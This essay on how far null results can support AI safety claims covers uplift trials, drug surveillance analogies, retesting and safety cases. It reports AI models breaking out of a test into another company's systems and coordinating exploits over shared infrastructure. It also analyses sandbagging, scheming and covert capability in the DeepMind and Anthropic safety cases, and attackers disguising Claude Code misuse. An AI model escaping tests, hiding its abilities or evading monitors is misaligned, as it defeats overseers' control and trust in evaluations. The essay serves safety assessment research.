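Hong and colleagues planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. About 75 people per group would then have given the trial 90 percent power, its chance of detecting the effect. But only 5 of the 76 people in the internet group finished. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with n people in each group, the smallest success rate p₂ that a trial can detect with 80 percent power, starting from a rate p₁, approximately satisfies

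(p₂ − p₁) × √n = 1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. Setting p₁ to 6.6 percent gives a p₂ of about 20 percent, so AI would have had to triple the success rate. The stricter test that Hong and colleagues used raises this to about 22 percent. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, and it had four. A trial with 80 percent power to detect a doubling would need about 250 people per group.

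The actual result is stronger evidence than a bare "not significant", because the AI group finished slightly *less* often. The table below gives the approximate power for four possible effects. It also gives the likelihood ratio for the actual counts, which is how probable they are under each effect compared with no effect. (Nobody knows the true rate without AI, so the calculation uses whichever rate suits each possibility best.)

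| If AI multiplied the rate of finishing by | Rate with AI | Power | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 9% | 15% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 13% | 39% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 20% | 79% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 33% | over 99% | 0.03 |

The trial is strong evidence against a fivefold effect and fairly good evidence against a threefold one. It provides little evidence about a doubling and almost none about the 1.4-fold effect that the pooled analysis suggests. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems right.

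The 95 percent interval includes the possibility that AI raises the share of people who finish by up to 6.9 percentage points. The trial would therefore have met a safety margin of 10 points but not one of 5. However, nobody had set a margin, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift matters.

Only nine of the 153 participants finished, so the work may have been too hard for even excellent advice to get many more of them to the end in eight weeks. A positive control, such as a third group that could ask an experienced biologist questions, would have helped to test this. If only about 6 percent of that group had finished too, the null result for AI would mean very little. The trial had no such group, although the AI group's faster progress in cell culture suggests that the trial could detect the effect of help on at least one task.

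Conditions in the trial also differed from those a real attacker would face. Participants got a working laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to find. But they could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Four times as accurate on a computer

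A computer-based trial from the same month had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours to work on some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

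This trial was smaller and less strict than Active Site's. It had 57 participants, 10 of whom alternated between working with AI and without it instead of being randomly assigned. Some participants found a few of the questions online, and Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that people in the internet group secretly used AI. Secret use would have made the benefit look smaller, though, and these flaws seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

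Chance does not explain the disagreement well either, since the interval for the main laboratory outcome ends at 2.62, just below where the other trial's interval begins. The trials measured different things. On a computer, a novice could succeed by passing on a model's answer, and models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the advice well enough to complete three separate tasks. If AI raised success in cell culture by a quarter but did not change success on the other two core tasks, the share of people finishing all three would rise from 6.6 to about 8 percent, which a trial of this size could hardly detect.

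The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts by the research groups SecureBio and RAND. It found that wrong advice contributed to this gap, in addition to the explanation many people would give, a lack of tacit knowledge (skill that comes only from practice).

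One of the core tasks began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choices there, and 12 of them went on to complete the task, or 21 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. If so, the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41 percent. (The people who planned correctly may also have been more capable in general, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone else up to that rate.)

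They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Part of the null result therefore came from faults that developers have since fixed, so that result is weaker evidence about today's models than about those of mid-2025.

Mid-2025 models clearly helped novices in the computer trial, so the case for inability depends on the laboratory trial, which was harder and noisier. A null result in the computer trial would have been more reassuring than the one in the laboratory, because the computer trial was the easier test.

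### How forecasters changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent.

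The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they saw the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them, although Parry and colleagues write that most slightly lowered them.

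A modest reduction in the estimate seems reasonable. AI helped less than people expected. Novices without AI also did worse than expected, which is a reason to lower the estimate however AI develops. But the trial provides little evidence about the models of 2028 or about accidents in professional laboratories. The forecasts also moved closer together, though the forecasters had by then seen one another's answers, so their agreement is not strong evidence that they are right.

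When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group finished, they raised their median estimate of the risk to 0.7 percent. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of an AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts may be too low if better advice matters as much as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest.

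### Trials and release dates

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, described its lessons for policy in a post for METR. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. This trial took eight weeks to run and required over a year of work by a team of four. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, with quicker benchmarks for each model in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict how much a model helps people. He thinks this schedule suits only releases that a company can at least partly reverse. A company that runs its own model can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows the model is more dangerous than it thought, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A company can't tighten the safeguards this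 way on an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. He sees a shortage of skilled staff as the bigger obstacle and says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward. That is true if participants can switch between models, as they did here, but then the trial can't show which model helped. Testing the models separately would require a different group of participants for each one.

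Small trials are quicker, but developers can read too much into them. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer Reflection describes a trial that tested whether its model Beam helped novices more than another model, Kimi K3, did. The novices wrote plans for recreating a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Citing the small sample and a significant outlier, Reflection writes that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". But a small sample and an outlier are reasons to conclude very little. Comparing two models also can't show that neither helps, since both might help a great deal. And if the outlier was a novice who did unusually well, that result may be the most important one in the trial.

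A comparison of two models can still show how much a new one adds. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was AI research, but biology trials could also use an outcome that can be measured for every participant. Every participant's program has a running time, so everyone contributes information, whereas the main result of the Active Site trial depended on the nine people who finished.

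### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. Someone with training knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so a model may make experts more dangerous long before it can help a beginner complete a whole project. On this view, regulators who wait for novices to succeed will act too late. Past attackers were often not novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science. OpenAI's early figures fit the critics' view, since experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but the groups were too small to establish the difference.

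The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass death. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the some 200,000 with doctorates in biology. Experts would then be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is quite possible when a novice's chance of success is close to zero, but it becomes less likely as AI raises that chance.

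The critics are right that a null result for novices can't support a claim about experts. It also doesn't settle the question for people in between, such as a chemist who needs help with biology, and there may be enough of them, with enough skill, to matter. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define. Experts also vary widely in skill, so in a small trial a difference between people could easily look like an effect of AI. To reduce this problem, each expert could do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. That works for a task that takes a day or two, but few experts would give up sixteen weeks to do the Active Site trial twice.

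## What a record of use without harm shows, and how long a test result lasts

An uplift trial follows a few hundred people at most, while a popular AI model has millions of users soon after its release. If months pass without a known catastrophe, the developer can argue that this use was a much larger test than any it could have run itself. The maker of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) could have made the same argument for five years before withdrawing the drug because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

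### Eighty million patients

More than 80 million people took rofecoxib between May 1999 and September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because of results from a trial of 2,586 people. The trial was designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report that 46 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on a placebo. After allowing for time in the study, the risk was 1.92 times as high with the drug (95 percent interval 1.19 to 3.11).

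Millions of patients had taken rofecoxib without this becoming obvious because the drug, like those discussed earlier, added to an illness that was already common. In the trial, the yearly rate of these events was 0.78 per 100 patients without the drug and 1.5 with it, so a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib for a year would expect less than one event at either rate.

Even a comparison group did not settle at first whether rofecoxib harmed the heart. In 2000, a trial of more than 8,000 people with arthritis found fewer heart attacks among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen, than among those taking rofecoxib. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the trial's investigators concluded that naproxen protected the heart. But Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials and found that, in the 21 completed by December 2000, the rate of cardiovascular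 events or deaths was already 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo (HealthDay, *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000*).

Ordinary medical records might also have revealed the risk sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used British records to check how soon it could have been detected. They found a significant difference three years after launch when they compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and after two years when they compared each patient's drug use just before the event with the same patient's earlier use.

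The three-year figure is probably safer to rely on. Every patient in the study had started rofecoxib before the event, but some of the earlier periods may predate their first dose, which would make the drug look more dangerous than it was. The risk was clearly higher only among people who had taken the drug continuously for more than three months, so millions of short prescriptions would have added little to the evidence.

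### Harms that nobody reports

Drug regulators have relied heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, but most side effects go unreported. The review *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched thoroughly for side effects and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had gone unreported. For specific serious reactions already linked to particular drugs, the figure was still 85 percent.

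Severe reactions can also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Only 4 percent were reported to the national monitoring program. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in 2026, still calls the overall extent of under-reporting unknown and relies on an estimate from 2006.

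Under-reporting greatly weakens a clean record. If a million people take a drug and nobody reports a certain harm, the rule of three puts the upper bound at 3 cases per million. But if only 6 percent of cases are reported, the bound is about 50 per million. At that rate, if ten people suffered the harm, there would still be a 54 percent chance that none of the cases was reported.

### How far a clean record reaches into the future

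Engineers have a similar problem with software that must almost never fail, such as flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume that its failure rate is constant and that the observer began with no idea what the rate was. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

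t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91 percent chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. So however long a program has run without failing, it has only even odds of running that long again without a failure.

The starting assumption is harsh because it treats very high failure rates as just as likely as low ones. An engineer who knows the program well may have good reason to be more optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but point out that the optimism must then come from something other than the test. Someone who concludes after 1,000 hours that a program will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed it beforehand.

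Observing a system in use takes far too long to establish the reliability that aircraft need. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. The expected wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. A program that receives one input a day in service, but can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing.

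Self-driving cars are an easier case, though still a hard one. Americans die on the roads about 1.09 times per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars killed people at about the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

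When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. That record was compatible with a death rate some 200 times that of human drivers. It was much more useful for judging common harms. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars matched them on that measure.

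### A quiet year for an AI model

AI models are used far more than any test fleet, so it is tempting to think that their records must be far stronger. They are stronger as evidence about a single conversation. But a model with ten times as many users also runs its risks ten times as often. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula these cancel out, and six quiet months give even odds of another six, whether the model has a million users or a billion. If use doubles after the first six months, the same record covers only the next three. (This is what the record supports by itself. Someone with other reasons to think the model harmless can be more confident.)

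Some people cite a lack of harm after a model's release as evidence of safety. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes skeptics who saw less reason to worry about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of hacking tests and had launched without leading to a cyber catastrophe.

A period without a visible disaster is stronger evidence of safety the more likely a dangerous model would have been to cause one by now. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, and that such a model would have about a 2 percent chance of leading to an attack each year. A year without an attack then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 and lowers our estimate to 19.7 percent. The first months count for even less, because preparing an attack would take time.

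Hacking is different because attacks can follow quickly. If a dangerous model had an 80 percent chance of causing a major attack within six months, and investigators were certain to trace such an attack to the model, six months with no attack traced to it would lower the same 20 percent estimate to about 5 percent. If investigators would trace only a quarter of such attacks, the estimate would drop only to about 17 percent. Spies who break into a network try not to be noticed, and a victim who finds them may never learn which tools they used.

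A record of use without harm also depends on who had the model and what safeguards limited them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that we can't infer a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS. Good behavior by those companies would be almost no evidence of what criminals would do with the model. If safeguards kept users from doing harm, the record is evidence that the safeguards worked, but not that the model would be safe if someone stole it and removed them.

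### What misuse reports can find

Developers also monitor their own services for misuse and publish some of what they find. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November it reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models.

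Developers' reports on misuse are strong evidence of ability when they describe a success, but much weaker evidence of safety when they describe none. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the groups it had caught were using its models to speed up familiar methods, and that it had not seen them gain new offensive abilities. But we don't know how much misuse OpenAI's search would miss, and the most skilled users are probably the least likely to be caught.

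The hackers in Anthropic's November report split their attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time, and posed as a security company doing authorized tests. Anthropic noticed them anyway, but nobody knows how many others it missed. A developer also can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers, or what a chemist does in a laboratory after asking a few ordinary questions.

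Developers can overlook even what happens in their own systems. CSIS cites a timeline of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Weeks earlier, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits, and OpenAI found out after they caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

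Drug researchers could at least estimate how many side effects went unreported, by examining patients closely and comparing the number they found with the number reported. AI developers could do something similar by secretly paying people to misuse their services and recording how many the monitors caught. Without an estimate of how much misuse the monitors catch, developers can't turn a report of no serious misuse into a likelihood ratio.

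### When the next model jumps

A null result from before release also becomes weaker evidence over time, because people build better tools around the same model and learn to use it better, which can raise its performance a good deal, as earlier sections showed. The result is even weaker evidence about the next model. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced n reliable products in a row. If we started with no idea how good the method was, the chance that the next product will also be reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten harmless models would thus leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is dangerous. That calculation assumes the eleventh resembles the others, which isn't true of a much more capable model.

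Mythos Preview clearly broke from its predecessors on cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI built an index from about 15 of these benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

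Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at *finding* flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked.

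Epoch AI responds that many skeptics were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. Those two models were close in capability, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, and some of the tests were too easy to show the difference. A reassuring result from an early version can therefore be out of date by the time the model is released.

A seven-month jump in capability can use up most of a safety margin. AISI has reported that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every few months. Suppose it doubles every four months, and a model on the trend can complete tasks a quarter as long as the ones that worry us. Models on the trend would reach the dangerous length in eight months, but a successor seven months ahead of the trend could reach it in one month.

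### How late a warning can come

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how long testers might take to notice that AI has crossed a threshold. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and let it rise by one unit per time step, with the threshold at 5. At each level of danger, the tests have some rate of detection. The probability of still having missed the crossing is

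P(miss) = e^(−S)

where S is the detection rate added up over all the levels between the threshold and the model's true level.

With good tests at every level, testers take half a time step on average to notice that the threshold has been crossed. At a quarter of that detection rate, the average delay is 1.5 steps, and testers have a little under a 10 percent chance of never noticing. Those results are fairly tolerable, but testers are much more likely to miss the crossing if testing thins out. If the weaker tests continue for only one unit past the threshold and the detection rate then drops to 0.1, S is 0.5 + 4 × 0.1, or 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40 percent. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing thins out, the chance is over 80 percent.

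Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they explain that detection rates for real tests are hard to estimate. Their model also assumes that danger has a single scale and that tests never give false alarms. Still, a set of tests can work well for years and then become useless within a few months once models pass the hardest one, a pattern also seen in AISI's cyber ranges. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests well above it. The harder tests reduce the risk of missing the threshold, and the others let testers see models approaching it.

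### How often companies retest

Company frameworks have dealt with aging test results differently. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months to allow for better tools and training. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no fixed interval and ties testing to new models and significant changes. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, which means reviewing the evidence but not necessarily repeating the tests.

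CSIS recommends evaluating models at regular intervals and again after any material change in performance. Regular evaluations suit a released model that improves gradually as people find better ways to use it. They offer little protection against a jump like that of Mythos Preview, which exceeded six months of ordinary progress in a single model. A successor therefore needs its own tests, even if its predecessor passed recently.

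## Combining null results in a safety case, and what outside reviewers found

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have dozens of null results from hacking challenges, expert ratings and uplift trials. None of these directly shows that the model is safe. For example, one might show only that the model did worse than a beginner on a set of puzzles. A safety case has to connect such results to the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk, and any step in that argument can fail.

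### From a test score to a claim about safety

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for one kind of harm, cyberattack. It starts with a broad claim that nobody can test directly, such as "the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers", and works down to narrow, testable claims in two ways. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each threat model. Substitution swaps a claim for a similar one that is easier to check, so "the model is bad at finding software flaws" becomes "the model did no better than a cybersecurity apprentice on this set of flaw-finding tasks".

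Each step needs a further assumption, which Goemans and colleagues write into the case as a side-claim. For a decomposition, the side-claim is that the list of parts is complete, and for a substitution, it is that the tasks and test conditions resemble the real ones. They also include defeaters, specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

One worry is that a model would make someone with no technical expertise who wants to attack critical infrastructure as effective as the next tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues divide the job into finding weaknesses and exploiting them, choose hacking challenges for each, and test the model in one or more setups, which may include an uplift trial. The developer has to show that the model doesn't bring the person up to the apprentice's level, and needs evidence, from experts or from people's scores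 on the same challenges, that the challenges are good indicators of real skill.

This works for familiar attacks, but nobody can write a proxy task for a type of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues would therefore have the developer watch for novel attacks after release and revise the safety case if any appear, so that part of the case is no longer an inability argument.

Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable risk" because tying test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a precision that nobody has yet. They assume that someone outside the safety case has already decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the model's benefits into account. If nobody has, the developer can complete every step of the template and still choose what the conclusion means.

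### How sure anyone can be of the whole argument

Suppose the claim about one attacker depends on three things: the challenges are fair proxies, the testers brought out the model's full ability, and the model scored below the apprentice. If we are 90 percent sure of each, and our doubts are independent, we should be 73 percent sure that all three are true. Our confidence in the claim itself should be at least that high, because the model could be harmless even if the argument is faulty.

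A full case also has to cover every attacker on the list. Suppose there are eight, and each still has a 3 percent chance of being a real danger after testing. The chance that at least one is a real danger is 22 percent if the eight are independent, 24 percent if no two can be real at once, and only 3 percent if they all depend on the same fact. To work out its overall confidence, a developer therefore needs to know how the dangers are related as well as how likely each one is.

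In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to put a confidence figure on a cyber inability argument. They found this difficult, but thought that trying to could improve the argument. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. They replaced the experts with language models to make the estimates easier to reproduce. But models trained on much the same text may all overlook the same problem, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

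### One flaw shared by every test

Overlapping doubts help a safety case that needs eight different claims to be true, but they weaken one that relies on eight tests to support the same claim, because one mistake can invalidate all eight.

Suppose a developer runs n tests for one capability. Each has a sensitivity of s and never gives a false alarm. Let e be the probability that, if the model is dangerous, a single flaw hides the danger from every test. The flaw could be a missing tool, a weak version of the model, or sandbagging. A dangerous model can then produce n null results in two ways. With probability e the flaw is present and no test finds anything. With probability 1 − e there is no such flaw, and all n tests happen to miss the danger, which has a probability of (1 − s)^n. A harmless model produces n null results every time, so

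likelihood ratio = e + (1 − e) × (1 − s)^n

As the number of tests grows, the second part shrinks toward zero but the first part doesn't change, so the ratio can never fall below e. In the table, each test has 80 percent sensitivity, and the starting chance that the model is dangerous is 20 percent.

| Null results | Ratio with no shared flaw | Ratio if e = 0.1 | Chance of danger if e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
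| 1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.136 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.100 | 2.4% |

The first test accounts for most of the drop in the chance of danger, and the last seven together lower it by about 0.2 percentage points. A developer that stopped at three tests and spent the rest of its budget on halving e would get a ratio of 0.058, which is lower than any number of extra tests could reach at the original e. It could also add tests that don't share the flaw. If the new tests had their own 10 percent chance of a common flaw, independent of the first, the floor on the ratio would drop from 0.1 to 0.01.

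False alarms can make a longer clean record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose each test also flags 10 percent of harmless models. A harmless model would then get through ten tests without an alarm only 35 percent of the time, while a model that deliberately failed every test would never raise one. With the same e, the ratio rises from about 0.15 after three null results to 0.29 after ten.

But e is usually a guess. Developers can look for particular flaws and fix them, but an estimate of e also has to cover the flaws they haven't thought of. Outside reviewers are useful because they may think of different flaws.

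### Could Gemini 2.5 Pro scheme?

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about whether the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. They argued that a model used inside the company would need two abilities to do this. It would have to get around oversight at the level of the most skilled humans (stealth), and reason about what it is and how people are running it (basic situational awareness). They gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness and found no concerning level of either. In their view, a model that doesn't succeed on these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

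The argument has some redundancy, because the model is safe if it lacks either ability. If each set of tests would miss the ability it looks for one time in five, and the misses were independent, both sets would miss a model capable of scheming only 4 percent of the time. But a model with both abilities could recognize the tests and fail them on purpose. A 10 percent chance of that raises the figure to 13.6 percent, as in the second row of the table.

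*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports what six outside reviewers found when they examined the argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to offset the developer's natural wish to show that it was. They looked at whether the tests measured the right abilities, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use.

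The outside reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and that current models did not reliably show the kinds of situational awareness the tests measured. They found only weak support for the claim that matters to a decision, which is that the model lacks these abilities in deployment. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. The situational awareness tests covered a narrow range of behavior, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. It was also unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and long-term memory that people might connect to it.

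The formula for a shared flaw shows how the same results can support one claim much better than the other. Suppose half of the models that would be stealthy enough to do harm in real use would do badly on these tasks. Then e is at least 0.5 for the claim about deployment. More tasks of the same kind would make us surer that the model is bad at such tasks, but could never bring the ratio for deployment below 0.5.

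The reviewers thought in terms of likelihood ratios but reported their main findings in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". Their reasons were that the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and more exact arithmetic would not settle the real disagreements, which were about what the tests measured and whether the results transferred. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for their own thinking but made little direct use of its results.

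Those are good reasons not to publish a single figure. A rough range would still have helped, because "weak" can describe very different amounts of evidence. A likelihood ratio of 0.9 would lower a 20 percent chance that the model was dangerous to 18 percent, while a ratio of 0.5 would lower it to 11 percent.

### Does severe harm require stealth?

The argument would have failed, even with perfect tests, if a model could do severe harm without one of the two abilities. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or data to support this reasoning and called it an intuitive analogy.

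They also offered counterexamples in which a single bad change got through the ordinary checks without anyone needing to be stealthy. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

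How much these cases count against DeepMind depends on what "severe" means, which its safety case did not define. The reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. The CrowdStrike case meets that definition, but the Knight Capital case doesn't. Elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harms as ones that "significantly harm humanity", and neither case would meet that standard. Both were also accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to make its sabotage look like an accident, which takes some stealth, though perhaps much less than the most skilled humans have. The CrowdStrike case is therefore a fair reason to doubt that DeepMind set its threshold for stealth low enough.

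DeepMind had raised some of these problems itself. It recognized that a model might get around human oversight, and it listed several possible defeaters (reasons the safety case might fail), some about its reliance on that oversight. It considered these defeaters important but expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the size of these risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also wanted the case to state what observations would invalidate it, because a developer is always working to improve some of the abilities in question. For example, a model is more useful when it understands its own situation.

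The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it only as research. That standard was demanding, but DeepMind's conclusion required strong evidence. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the argument and its tests, and regarded the gaps as typical of the field.

### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

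Anthropic made a related argument in its August 2026 risk report, which covers its models up to July 15, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The report's first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that a model with harmful aims would probably be bad at acting on them unnoticed.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the main evidence, which is that the models do badly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively. These are four different skills, and a model would need some combination of them to carry out a long secret plan, so the null results look fairly strong as a set.

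But the tests may share a flaw because they measure covert action. A model that excels at hacking needs a separate skill, underperforming convincingly, to hide its talent from a hacking test, while a model that excels at covert action already has that skill. So e, the chance that every test would miss a dangerous model, could be much higher here than for other capabilities. Mowshowitz objects more bluntly that the evidence comes from evaluations, and strong covert capabilities could include recognizing an evaluation. Even so, he thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true for now.

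Anthropic could reply that a model also needs a reason to hide its abilities. If a well-behaved model tries its best to deceive a monitor when testers ask it to, and fails, that is evidence of inability. This reply is sound, but it assumes that the model is cooperating with the testers. An inability argument about covert capabilities therefore also needs some evidence about the model's aims, or training on the task itself to bring the ability out.

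Anthropic acknowledges this doubt. The first limitation it lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale and of more awareness of evaluations than it has detected. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that if the first of the report's eight main claims about misalignment were false, many of the others would fail. A reader who doubts the first claim therefore can't treat the other seven as independent support for the safety case.

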